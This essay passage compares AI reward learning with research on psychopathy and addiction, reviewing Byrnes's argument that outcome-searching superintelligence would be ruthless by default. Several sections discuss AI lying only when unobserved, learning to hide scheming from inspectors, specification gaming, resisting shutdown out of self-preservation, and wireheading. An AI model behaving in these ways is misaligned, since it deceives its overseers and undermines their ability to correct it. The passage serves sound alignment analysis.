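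For a comparison with AI, callousness matters more than the total score, and it is also the part of psychopathy best supported as a real trait. Chang and colleagues describe research finding that some children have callous traits and often keep them as they grow up. The DSM recognises these traits in children with conduct problems under the name "limited prosocial emotions". Their early onset also distinguishes psychopathy from the "acquired sociopathy" that sometimes follows prefrontal damage in adults.

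### A missing drive, a weak drive or a fault in attention

The idea that a social drive is missing has the least support. Callousness and the differences in brain activity both come in degrees. High scorers respond weakly to other people's pain, but some respond about as much as anyone when they try. Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues also describe an experiment with violent offenders who had both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy. Part of their cingulate cortex reacted less than usual to fearful faces, and a single dose of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, counteracted this. A drug might strengthen a weak response, but it is hard to see how one dose could supply a response the brain could not produce. This is only a hint, because other oxytocin studies have had mixed results.

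A fault in attention best explains the punishment experiments, mainly because Newman and Kosson found that the problem appears only when there is also something to win. It may also explain the dot task. It can even explain why people respond more when told to feel something, since this also directs their attention to it. But Decety's high scorers responded weakly even when they were shown another person's injury and told to think about it. Inattention also doesn't explain why anyone would enjoy embarrassing people.

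An unusually weak social drive fits these results better, and it could also produce some of the inattention. People learn to notice what has mattered to them before. A child who gets little from other people's happiness, and is not much bothered by their distress, has little reason to learn to watch for either. By adulthood he may have a real difficulty with attention that began as a difference in what he found rewarding. The reverse is also possible, because a child who seldom noticed other people's distress would have few chances to learn from it. Experiments on adult prisoners can't show which came first.

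The callous side of psychopathy therefore looks most like a weak social drive, perhaps combined in some people with enjoyment of cruelty. Trouble responding to punishment looks more like a separate problem of attention, and it may be just as common in antisocial people who are not callous. Both conclusions are tentative because the groups studied were small and the scan results conflict. But none of these experiments gives good reason to think that any participant lacked social drives entirely, as the AI that Byrnes expects to be ruthless would.

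## Whether an AI without human social drives would resemble a psychopath

Byrnes uses the term "ruthless sociopath" for a future AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals, and that wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died, including the people who built it. He doesn't mean the term as a diagnosis. He expects artificial superintelligence to fit this description unless researchers invent a way to prevent it.

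### The argument for ruthlessness by default

Byrnes presents his argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An AI that can do very difficult things, such as running an innovative company for years, must have some way of finding actions that work. It can search for actions that lead to the outcomes it wants, or it can imitate skilled people.
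2. An AI that searches for outcomes will be ruthless unless something in its reward function counteracts this.
3. In humans, innate social drives counteract it.
4. Nobody yet knows how to write such drives as code.
5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers who want superintelligence will have to rely on the search for outcomes.

If all this is right, superintelligence will by default be indifferent to people.

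The first step is that an AI choosing its actions at random would never build a company, so if an AI does build one, something must explain its success. Readers asked how Byrnes could be sure that imitation and search are the only two explanations. One suggested letting a language model think at length and then training it on its best results, or building ordinary software that calls on language models at many points. Byrnes doubts that either could produce centuries of new science. He adds that if another route to superintelligence existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a sensible guess, but it doesn't rule out other routes. A more serious weakness is that real systems can combine imitation with search, and the argument leaves open how much search it takes to make a system ruthless.

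An AI that searches for ways to bring about an outcome might become ruthless. If its goal is for a certain person to be happy, it considers everything that would make this more likely, including drugging the person by force. That would work very well, and nothing in the goal counts against it. A penalty for lying has a similar problem, because it applies only when someone notices the lie, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that anyone who built reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s knows this pattern from experience, and he points to a 2020 DeepMind post on "specification gaming", in which agents earn reward without doing what their designers wanted. Such cases show that agents ignore whatever their reward leaves out, but not that every goal endangers people. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips.

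One reader objected that a planner maximises its own learned estimate of value, not anything in the world directly, and that this estimate could favour keeping promises as easily as making money. This is true, but something in the reward function would have to make it favour keeping promises, and the argument already allows for that. The reader also noted that a powerful planner tends to find plans that score well only because the estimate is wrong about them. An AI that valued keeping promises might therefore settle on plans that only resemble doing so. But an AI that regularly made this mistake would be bad at most jobs, so developers have a commercial reason to solve at least part of the problem.

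The claim about humans met more resistance. Another reader argued that history is full of people who were cruel for fun or convenience, and that a very particular arrangement of incentives keeps most of us decent. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical in which Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is snowed in with her daughter Beth, who is about to die. Nobody will ever find out what Alice does. She could torture Beth out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or try to comfort her. Byrnes predicts that more than nine in ten people in Alice's position would comfort Beth. The reader agreed that people care about each other for its own sake, but thought this motive was too weak to do much against other incentives, and said that plenty of people decide not to look after their parents.

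The story shows that incentives can't be the whole explanation. But a mother and her dying child are close to the most favorable example Byrnes could have chosen, and an AI would relate to most people more as a stranger would. It is safer to say that social drives contribute to human decency alongside culture and a rough balance of power. Byrnes similarly concedes that, for all he knows, a person must grow up in a human body, in a human community, at human speed to become kind, and developers couldn't reproduce those conditions for an AI.

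### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes traces much of human decency to two innate rewards. One of these, sympathy reward, comes from thinking that someone we care about feels well. Suppose Ana's friend Ben has broken his arm. Ana has learned from her own life what pain is and what tends to go with it, so thinking of Ben's broken arm makes her think of pain. A learned predictor sends a simple signal of this to innate circuits in her hypothalamus and brainstem. Because Ana sees Ben as a friend, those circuits respond with negative reward. The thought of Ben recovering is pleasant by comparison, and she gradually learns to value whatever makes her friends feel better.

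If Ana regarded Ben as an enemy, the same circuits would reward her for his pain. This might describe some of the people in Foulkes's survey who said they enjoyed embarrassing others. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests leaving this hostile version out of AI. He thinks this could cause a problem, because sympathy seems to work by briefly simulating what the other person feels, and an AI that had never felt spite might be unable to simulate it.

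Approval reward comes from thinking that someone you admire thinks well of you. Byrnes describes it in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), with an imaginary woman called Zoe as the example. The reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. You feel good if Zoe seems pleased while paying attention to you, and bad if she seems displeased. The reaction then spreads to similar situations, including when Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think.

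Byrnes believes that most people get approval reward in this way thousands of times a day, and that it grows into pride. On his account, someone saving for a car feels pleasure right away, because they are proud of the plan and can imagine telling their friends about it, even though they seem to be putting up with something unpleasant now for a benefit in three months.

Approval reward depends on what a person is thinking. A man who plans to cheat Zoe may picture how she would feel about the plan, and this is unpleasant straight away, even if she could never find out. Ordinary reward for good behaviour doesn't have this effect, because it depends on what an observer sees. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules.

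An AI with sympathy reward alone would care only about how people felt. The surest way to make them feel good might be to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. The AI's only reason to respect their objections would be that people feel bad when they object, and the heroin would stop them from feeling bad. Byrnes thinks approval reward discourages such treatment in humans, because it leads people to take pride in respecting what others want. Most people would be ashamed to do something to a friend that the friend had begged them not to do.

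Approval reward has its own dangers, since a powerful AI that simply wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes that pride in being honest and helpful could outweigh the wish for applause, but sympathy reward and approval reward would also have to balance each other. He argues that a suitable balance should exist. Very strong sympathy reward would lead an AI to force pleasure on people, and very weak sympathy reward would do nothing, so some strength in between should do something useful without overriding every other motive. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because an AI might go straight from ignoring people to drugging them as sympathy reward grew stronger.

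### Psychopathy as a weakness in both rewards

Byrnes tentatively attributes psychopathy to low physiological arousal. Thinking about another person normally produces some arousal, such as a faster heartbeat. In his model, the brain multiplies both sympathy reward and approval reward by this arousal, but does not do the same for hunger and most other drives. Someone with unusually low arousal would therefore have weak social rewards but an ordinary appetite for food.

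Suppose a cruel joke is worth 3 to the person who makes it, and the victim's hurt is worth −10 to them at full arousal. The total is −7, so the person keeps quiet. At a fifth of that arousal, the hurt counts for only −2, the total is 1, and the person makes the joke. Their social drives still work but are too weak to change this decision. In an AI without social drives, the hurt would count for zero, so no amount of it could outweigh even the smallest gain.

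The theory fits the evidence that callousness comes in degrees. It may also explain why the psychologist Martha Stout regards appeals for pity as a telltale sign of a sociopath. Byrnes suggests that most people dislike being pitied, whereas someone with weak approval reward finds seeking pity a useful strategy with no downside.

But the evidence for weak approval reward is poor. In Foulkes's survey, people with psychopathic traits enjoyed admiration about as much as others did, when they should have enjoyed it less if approval meant little to them. Byrnes could reply, as Foulkes and colleagues suggested, that such people want admiration for what they can get out of it. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would then fit people who want admiration as well as people who don't. Larsen also disputes that people with psychopathy have weaker bodily reactions.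 And the circuit that is supposed to do the multiplying is still a hypothesis, since nobody has yet identified its cells.

### Writing social drives as code

Programmers can easily reward an AI when its score in a game goes up, but rewarding it when it believes that someone is in pain is much harder, because that belief is a pattern of activity in an enormous learned model whose parts have no labels. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers three ways to find it. The AI could have human-like emotions and learn to recognise them in others by comparison with its own. Programmers could let it learn concepts of people's feelings by watching YouTube, then find and label those concepts in the model. Or they could build the concepts by hand, which Byrnes thinks is close to incoherent, because the hard part is knowing how pain relates to everything else in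 the world. He leans towards searching the model.

The labels would also have to stay accurate as the AI learns. If programmers keep correcting the label on the AI's concept of honesty as new examples come in, some examples will eventually reward the wrong thing, perhaps in situations involving new technology. If they stop, the AI will still keep learning, and its concept of honesty may change until the old label no longer fits. Byrnes finds both outcomes hard to accept, but he would mostly choose to keep correcting, on the grounds that people's values already develop that way.

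The AI must also apply these concepts to the right beings. Human brains seem to recognise other people partly by innate reactions to faces, voices, gait and touch. Some animals trigger these reactions too, though people disagree about cases such as flies. An AI that applied the concepts to too few beings might care about us as little as most of us care about bacteria, and one that applied them too widely might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Identifying the right beings may be the easiest part of the problem, because ordinary software can already detect faces and speech.

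Approval reward would require the AI to interact with living people. The best setting Byrnes can think of is conversation, in which someone asks for help with a problem, the AI solves it, and the person says "great!" One advantage is that the programmers could choose whom the AI admires. But the AI could become a flatterer. Byrnes expects that it would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react immediately to how an answer comes across.

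To get around this, Byrnes proposes giving an AI a strong innate dislike of confusion, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding the truth and telling it to others. He has in mind the second of two ways that Bob might become a proud wine expert. Bob might do so because his friends admire wine experts, or he might love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty the second way, and wonders whether he finds the idea comfortable just because it is familiar. He calls the scheme convoluted and expects it to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are even worse.

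The claim that nobody can yet write social drives as code is well supported, since Byrnes has worked on the problem for years and has only a sketch. But he thinks a solution probably exists, so "by default" in his conclusion means "unless somebody finds the solution and developers use it". He is not optimistic that this will happen, because far more money goes into making these agents powerful than into making them safe.

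### The evidence from language models

Language models mostly treat people decently, and many are already very capable. Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, which he attributes to their imitation of people. In February 2026 he expected that models that depended on imitation would never get far beyond human knowledge. New results could easily overturn that forecast, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. He thinks any language model that does go far beyond human knowledge will have done so by searching for outcomes, and that this will make it ruthless.

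One of his more hopeful readers pointed out that companies work hard on alignment, their methods keep improving, and customers will refuse to buy AI that behaves badly. This is a good reason to expect AI that appears to behave well. But customers can't reject a fault they don't notice, so an AI that was pleasant for the wrong reasons would sell just as well.

Another reader argued that it is hard to seem trustworthy for years without being so. Someone who exploited their friends whenever they could get away with it would soon lose some of them, and developers can inspect an AI much more closely than friends can inspect each other. Byrnes replied that keeping track of two stories is easy, as we do when we discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks people find lying tiring for emotional reasons, which wouldn't affect a sociopath. He expects inspection to reveal scheming, but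 developers who then trained the AI until the signs disappeared might only have taught it to hide its scheming.

Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a feature for the University of Southern California, describes less reassuring behaviour. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology there, prompts chatbots to adopt the Dark Triad personalities: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. They do so with little encouragement and often become darker than she asked. When she prompts them to be very kind, they come out roughly neutral. This alone proves little, since playing a villain doesn't make a chatbot a villain any more than it does an actor. More worryingly, she says that a model that was told Paris is the capital of Germany began making racist remarks and talking about killing humans. If a few wrong answers can do that, decency learned by imitation may be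 easy to undo.

There is disagreement about whether a model's good character would survive as the model keeps learning. One reader thought this more likely than not, because people interpret new experiences in light of values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and because developers could keep training the model's character for as long as it learned.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years and have to invent new sciences, as humanity did. If they kept whatever ideas seemed right, mistakes would build on mistakes, so they would have to check their ideas against results. Each round of learning from results would dilute what they had absorbed from human text, and Byrnes thinks they would eventually lose all the kindness they had learned from it.

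In terms of the equations for learned value, a language model's decency is like a learned value with no innate drive behind it. When the juice in the earlier example failed to arrive, the light that predicted it lost half its value in a single trial. Kindness would fade in much the same way if the model kept being kind in later training and wasn't rewarded for it. It needn't fade if developers continue to reward it, or if later training seldom includes situations where kindness matters. Byrnes could therefore be right about the sealed box, where nobody is left to reward kindness, but wrong about models whose developers continue to train their character.

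Humans get reward from social drives throughout their lives. A language model that lost its decency would therefore be more like an adult who grew up with social drives and then lost them than like someone who had been callous since childhood.

When a reader asked what would change his mind, Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation, and it wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a language model had so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning was no longer readable in any language, and it still behaved well. The good behaviour of today's models is some evidence against his view, but it doesn't test the case he is surest about, an AI trained without imitation.

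### Vulnerability as a route to care

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, also compare AI to sociopaths, but their proposed remedy is to make AI itself vulnerable. Most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and respond suitably. They argue that this promotes sociopathic behaviour, because a machine can do both without being affected by anyone's suffering.

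The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who both also worked on the 2023 paper. According to Crable, they proposed that an AI should treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio has since received a US patent for the idea.

Simple machines already maintain homeostasis, meaning they keep internal variables in balance. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) gives the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, returning to its charging station. The Roomba keeps its battery charged but has no concern for its owner, so a machine needs something more than vulnerability to care about others.

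Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that an agent that could die would want to keep many possible futures open. Other agents can help by sharing resources and information, so an agent that planned far enough ahead would have reason to protect them. It might even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

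However, a calculating psychopath also looks after people who are useful, and this kind of care would last only as long as the AI needed us. Psychopathy also shows that vulnerability isn't enough to make someone care about others. People with psychopathy have mortal bodies and depend on others, yet participants in Decety's study who scored high on psychopathy responded strongly only when they imagined the injury as their own.

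Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the missing link in simulations. In the simplest one, two agents needed food but only one could reach it. At each step it could eat or pass food to its partner. A well-fed agent had a one in ten chance of becoming hungry at each step, and the run ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row. An agent that tried only to control its own hunger let its partner starve. So did an agent that could see how hungry its partner was. The agents learned to share when Yoshida and Man changed the quantity they were trying to reduce:

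D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Each D measures how far an agent is from being well fed, so half of the partner's hunger now counted as the agent's own. In a harder version, the agent had to carry food across a grid and infer its partner's hunger from an outward expression. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent only knew about the hunger, about 2,150 when it shared the hunger without observing it separately, and more than 2,600 when it both observed and shared it.

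This result was almost guaranteed, because the new formula made the agent's reward depend on its partner's hunger as well as its own. It still clearly illustrates that knowing about someone's need is different from caring about it. The experiment isn't a fair test of whether vulnerability leads to care, even though every agent was vulnerable and those without the added term never learned to help. Christov-Moore and Juliani have in mind agents that try to survive, and these agents gained almost nothing by living longer. They earned reward when their hunger fell and lost it when their hunger rose, and over time these cancelled out.

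There are two obstacles to building a useful AI this way. First, the agent learned to read its partner's expressions by studying its own, which worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents identical expressions. An AI's inner states and outward signs might be nothing like ours, so it might not be able to learn to read us by studying itself. Second, the shared hunger has the same flaw as sympathy reward, because it gives the agent a reason to lower its partner's hunger by any means, whether or not the partner agrees.

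Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge a further risk of making an AI vulnerable, which is that a drive to preserve itself might lead it to resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful AI with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. That may be true, but a stake in the world makes an AI safer only if it also cares about the people in it.

### Where the comparison misleads

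A 2022 essay on the internet forum LessWrong used the prison experiments on counting dots and avoiding losses to advise engineers. It recommended building AI that automatically predicts how each action would affect others, can't choose to ignore these predictions when making decisions, and learns reliably from punishment.

Predicting how people will feel is as useful to a manipulator as to a friend. The essay allowed for this by having the AI give a low value to actions that make people sad. But designers would need a way to produce that low value, which brings back the problem of writing a social drive as code. The advice about punishment is less relevant to current AI. In the equation for reward prediction error, a loss of 700 points has as large an effect as a gain of 700, so a standard agent has no special difficulty learning from losses. The essay predicted that future agents would develop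 separate systems for approaching rewards and avoiding harm, in which case the harm-avoidance system could fail on its own.

Byrnes objected in the comments to the essay's talk of "deficits". He wrote that he doesn't enjoy scary films, but that this needn't mean anything in his brain is broken. It could be one of many settings that differ between people. The distinction matters to engineers because a broken part would interfere with some ability and might show up in testing, while an AI without social drives would have nothing broken and could pass every test of what it understood about people.

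Psychopathy also comes with traits that an indifferent AI need not share. Many people with high psychopathy scores are impulsive, easily bored and bad at sticking to plans. Byrnes attributes these traits to low arousal, and he suspects that some people with psychopathy are cruel partly to relieve boredom. An AI could instead lack social drives because nobody wrote any. It could then be patient and careful, so the human traits don't show that a ruthless AI would be too erratic to be dangerous. Such an AI would also have no particular taste for cruelty, and would hurt people only when this helped it reach some other goal.

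An assessor who knew such an AI well might give it the highest PCL-R scores for lack of empathy and remorse. But it could score close to zero for impulsiveness, proneness to boredom and past offences, and so fall below the cut-off for psychopathy.

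## Addiction: a drug that keeps raising learned value

Psychopathy seems to involve a fault in the social drives, whereas in addiction the drives may be ordinary, and many theories place the fault in what the person learns from them. Researchers disagree about how to define addiction, but most definitions describe someone who keeps taking a drug despite serious harm, and often despite saying that they want to stop. Many people who take drugs never become addicted.

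### How drugs raise dopamine

Cocaine blocks neurons from reabsorbing the dopamine they release, so the dopamine stays active longer. Amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine. Nicotine stimulates dopamine neurons through receptors that normally respond to another chemical messenger, and heroin raises dopamine indirectly.

The reward prediction error normally falls to zero once a reward is expected. If dopamine carries this error, a drug that raises dopamine chemically could produce the signal for "better than expected" at every dose, even when the reward is expected.

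*Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews dopamine recordings in rats, which partly fit this idea. As rats learn that a cue predicts food, the burst of dopamine moves from the food to the cue. When rats give themselves cocaine, the cue also comes to trigger a burst, but the drug keeps producing its own bursts no matter how well the rats predict it. The drug's bursts start late, last a long time and don't line up with anything the rat is doing, so they are a rather imprecise teaching signal.

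The evidence from people is even more mixed. *A salience misattribution model for addictive-like behaviors* (Kalhan, Redish and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people dependent on cocaine released less dopamine than others in response to the drug. Other studies found a larger release in response to cues that predict the drug. The drug's direct effect on dopamine may therefore shrink as addiction develops.

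### Redish's equation

The neuroscientist David Redish turned the idea into a model in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). He changed the formula for the prediction error to:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error can never fall below D.

Suppose a dose brings a reward of 1, nothing follows it, and the learning rate is 0.2. Without D, the learned value climbs towards 1 and levels off. If D is 0.5, the first dose produces an error of 1.5, which raises the value to 0.3, and by the fifth dose the value has just passed 1. From then on the error stays at 0.5, so each further dose adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the value.

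| Doses taken | Value of an ordinary reward (r = 1) | Value of a larger reward (r = 1.5) | Value of the drug (r = 1, D = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.51 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 10.51 |

The larger reward is shown for comparison. If D were added to the error with no minimum, the drug would follow that column exactly and its value would settle at 1.5. Extra dopamine alone therefore doesn't make the value grow without limit. That growth comes from the minimum, because no increase in the learned value can cancel it.

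Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value grows without limit, because the brain adapts to drugs. He tried a version in which every dose weakens the effect of all later rewards and drugs by 1 per cent. In the example, that would make the drug's value level off at about 10.5.

Because of the minimum on the error, the drug's value rises even when a dose makes someone violently ill. If r is −10, the error is still 0.5 and the value still goes up by 0.1. No outcome of taking the drug can lower its value. *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations* (Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues, 2023) points out a related mistake. Redish wrote that his equation reduces to the normal one when D is 0, but as written it then forbids negative errors. A light that used to predict juice would keep its value forever after the juice stopped. Kalhan and colleagues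 fix this by applying the minimum only when there is a drug.

### Sensitivity to cost

The model predicts that people become less sensitive to a drug's cost the more they use it. A cost of 2 outweighs the drug's value after ten doses, but after fifty doses the drug's value exceeds that cost by about 3.5. In Redish's simulations, raising the cost reduced choices of an ordinary reward about twice as steeply as choices of the drug. The simulated agents always responded to cost and would take a large enough alternative reward instead of the drug, but the alternative had to be larger the more experience they had with the drug.

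Experiments with rats support this less than they first seem to. In a common test, a rat must press a lever once for the first reward, twice for the next, then four times, then eight, until it gives up. Rats usually keep going longer for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let these rats choose between levers for cocaine and saccharin, they reliably chose saccharin.

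In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, one based on habit and one on planning, which value cocaine differently. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, so a rat that has just had some will do more of whatever it is doing, including pressing a lever. When 23 rats had to wait ten minutes after each reward, long enough for the stimulation to wear off, they stopped working for cocaine at about the same number of presses per reward as for sweet water. So for most rats, cocaine's apparent high value was probably a side effect of the drug.

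Marks and colleagues (2010) tested the growth in value directly. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and made the other deliver smaller doses. In Redish's model, the remaining lever should still have gained value, because any dose of cocaine adds some. Redish acknowledges that the results did not fit this prediction.

His answer is that only some animals become addicted. A minority of rats do choose cocaine over saccharin, and these rats will also endure electric shocks to get it. The model may describe only these rats. That is reasonable, since only a minority of human users become addicted, but it means that an average across all animals can't refute the model. To test it, researchers would have to identify the vulnerable animals beforehand and show that the drug's learned value keeps rising only in them.

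### Blocking

Redish's most distinctive prediction concerns blocking, in which a rat learns little or nothing about a light if a tone played with it already predicts the food. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons don't react when no reward follows a blocked cue presented alone, because the animal wasn't expecting one.

In Redish's model, the prediction error never reaches zero when the reward is a drug instead of food. If a light is added to a tone that already predicts the drug, both should therefore gain value, and blocking should fail. Blocking did fail when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons.

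Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler ran the test with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking occurred, as it does with food. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine prolongs the effect of dopamine but tends to make the neurons that release it fire less, whereas nicotine makes them fire in bursts, as a real prediction error does.

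The experiment used 134 rats, trained with either food or nicotine. Half of each group had learned that one cue predicted the reward before a second cue was introduced, and the other half had not. Afterwards the rats could press a lever that switched on the second cue or a lever that did nothing. A rat with no interest in the cue would make about 50 per cent of its presses on the first lever. With food, the figure was 69 per cent for rats that had not learned an earlier cue and 59 per cent for those that had, a reduction known as blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 55 and 57 per cent.

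The nicotine groups didn't differ, which Jaffe and colleagues take as support for Redish. But neither group was clearly above 50 per cent, so the rats may have learned nothing about the second cue in either group, in which case the test could not have shown blocking. The better evidence comes from the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. They made 74 per cent of their presses for the second cue, down from 91 per cent for the first, but with only seven rats the drop was not statistically significant.

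According to Redish's later description, most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and the high responders showed none, "exactly as predicted". But Jaffe and colleagues found no blocking in the nicotine group as a whole, and seven animals are too few to support a strong conclusion. The cocaine result is more serious, because Redish built the model on assumptions about cocaine.

### Models that weight learning differently

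In a 2009 model by Zhang and colleagues, the drug's cue multiplies the reward. If the multiplier is 2 and the reward is 5, the agent behaves as if the reward were 10. The learned value then settles at a finite level and blocking occurs normally, which fits the cocaine experiments better. Kalhan and colleagues object that the same multiplier would also magnify anything bad that followed the drug, so people would give up a harmful drug faster than other harmful things.

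Kalhan and colleagues (2021) propose that people with addiction misattribute salience, treating drug cues as more informative than they are. Good experiences with the drug then change their expectations too much, while bad experiences and rewards unrelated to drugs change them too little. Suppose a drug's effect is equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth −1), so its true average value is 0. Someone who learns from good effects at a rate of 0.2 and from bad ones at 0.02 will end up valuing the drug at about 0.8. Their choices are sensible given that learned value, but the value is too high.

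As evidence, Kalhan and colleagues point to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps people revise their expectations. In people with a drug dependence, it tends to react strongly to drug cues and weakly to mistakes. People who use cannabis heavily, for example, were worse than others at noticing and correcting their errors. These studies compare groups, so the differences could have come before the drug use or resulted from it. Kalhan and colleagues suggest a sharper test, in which a drug picture and a neutral picture appear together and only one of them predicts winning money. People with a dependence should tend to credit the drug picture and be slow to notice when the neutral one becomes the better predictor.

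The 2023 paper expresses this in equations that multiply each error by a weight, which depends on how good recent surprises have been. If they have averaged +0.5, a new error of +0.5 gets a weight of about 1.7 and an error of −0.5 gets a weight of 1, leaving aside a further term for delay. This may help to explain gambling, which involves no drug and so no D. But for drugs the equations keep Redish's minimum, so the value still grows without limit, and faster than before.

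None of these changes explains relapse very well. If the minimum applies only when the drug is present, a cue that isn't followed by the drug produces a large negative error. At a learning rate of 0.2, eleven such trials would lower the cue's value from 10.5 to below 1, yet people return to drugs after years without them. *The utility of a latent-cause framework for understanding addiction phenomena* (Pisupati, Langdon and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people don't overwrite what they learned. When things change abruptly, as when someone stops using, they start learning about a new situation and keep the old memories intact. A familiar street or a stressful week can then make it seem that the old situation has returned, which brings back their high expectations of the drug.

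### How many people recover

Anyone who models addiction with a drug value that only rises has to explain why so many people stop. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a national survey of American adults that 84 per cent of people who had ever been dependent on nicotine would eventually stop meeting the criteria for dependence. The figures were 91 per cent for alcohol, 97 per cent for cannabis and 99 per cent for cocaine. Half of those dependent on cocaine stopped meeting the criteria within about five years of becoming dependent, compared with about 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine.

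These numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the survey relied on memory and missed people who had died or were in prison. But the missing cases would have to outnumber the ones the survey found to turn 99 per cent into a minority.

The most famous case is that of American soldiers in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and pure. About a fifth of enlisted men said they had been addicted to narcotics during their tour. The sociologist Lee Robins followed up a large sample after they came home. Of those who had been addicted in Vietnam, 5 per cent became addicted again within ten months, and 12 per cent within three years. About half used heroin again at some point, so most of those who used it again did not become readdicted.

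The veterans may still have valued heroin after they came home. They had learned to value it in barracks, among other soldiers, during a war, and little in their home towns resembled that. In Pisupati's terms, the old situation seldom came back. People who return from a clinic to the same friends and the same flat encounter it far more often. But the veterans who used heroin again are a problem for Redish's model, because each new dose should have raised its value further.

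Paying people to stay off drugs also works, at least for a while. Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people with cocaine dependence the same counselling, and gave half of them vouchers for goods whenever a urine test found no cocaine. The vouchers were worth more the longer someone went without a positive test. In the voucher group, 75 per cent stayed in treatment for the full 24 weeks, against 40 per cent of the others. The longest period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group.

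Redish's 2004 paper suggests an explanation. The voucher is a competing reward that sometimes outweighs the drug, and it works less well for people who have used the drug longer because the drug's value is higher for them. But many of these people had presumably risked things worth far more than a voucher. If the drug's value had grown until it outweighed a job or a marriage, a few dollars should not have made much difference.

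### Disease or choice

In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (reviewed by Lewis (2011) in *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*), the psychologist Gene Heyman takes such findings as evidence that addiction is not a disease. In his view, people with an addiction are still making choices, though bad ones, and most of them stop when their lives give them enough reason to.

Choice theorists have to explain why anyone would keep choosing something they want to give up. One answer is the way people discount the future. Suppose the value of a reward is divided by 1 + the number of days until it arrives. A drug worth 10 today beats a health benefit worth 30 four days away, because that benefit is worth only 30/5 = 6 today. A week earlier, the drug was worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the health benefit 30/12 = 2.5, so the person sincerely planned to abstain. This explanation requires no fault in learning and no D.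 Discounting also explains why small vouchers can work, since a voucher arrives at once and better health does not.

People who regard addiction as a brain disease emphasise how often treatment fails. McLellan and colleagues (2000) estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of patients return to drug use within a year of treatment, and compared this to relapse in asthma and high blood pressure. Drugs also leave lasting changes in the brain. According to Keiflin and Janak, connections onto dopamine neurons stayed stronger for at least three months in rats that had given themselves cocaine, while the same change after food lasted a week. Recovery doesn't prove there was no disease, since people also recover from pneumonia.

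That last point is correct, but paying someone to recover from pneumonia wouldn't help. The evidence counts strongly against the idea that people with an addiction have no control over their drug use. It doesn't show that stopping is easy, or that it is equally hard for everyone. People who reach clinics often have more severe addictions and other disorders, which may be why clinicians see so much relapse even though recovery is common in surveys.

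*Rethinking computational models of addiction* links prediction-error models to the disease view because these models portray addiction as a pathological compulsion. Yet the agent in Redish's model compares options, responds to price and takes better offers. The disagreement about the word "disease" therefore matters less for the model than the evidence about blocking and recovery. Redish now calls addiction a symptom that can have many causes. For example, someone who robs a shop for drug money is planning rather than acting out of habit, and a teenager who smokes because he thinks it looks attractive is mistaken about the facts.

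### What D would be in an artificial agent

In software, the counterpart of D would be anything that keeps the prediction error above zero however high the learned value gets. A programmer might set a minimum on the error to keep an agent from giving up too early, without noticing that this makes the learned values keep rising. A bug, or an intruder with access to the variable that stores the error, could have the same effect. In a brain-like AI, which never stops learning, such a fault could begin at any time and its effects could build up for years. An agent that learned to cause the fault itself would be wireheading.

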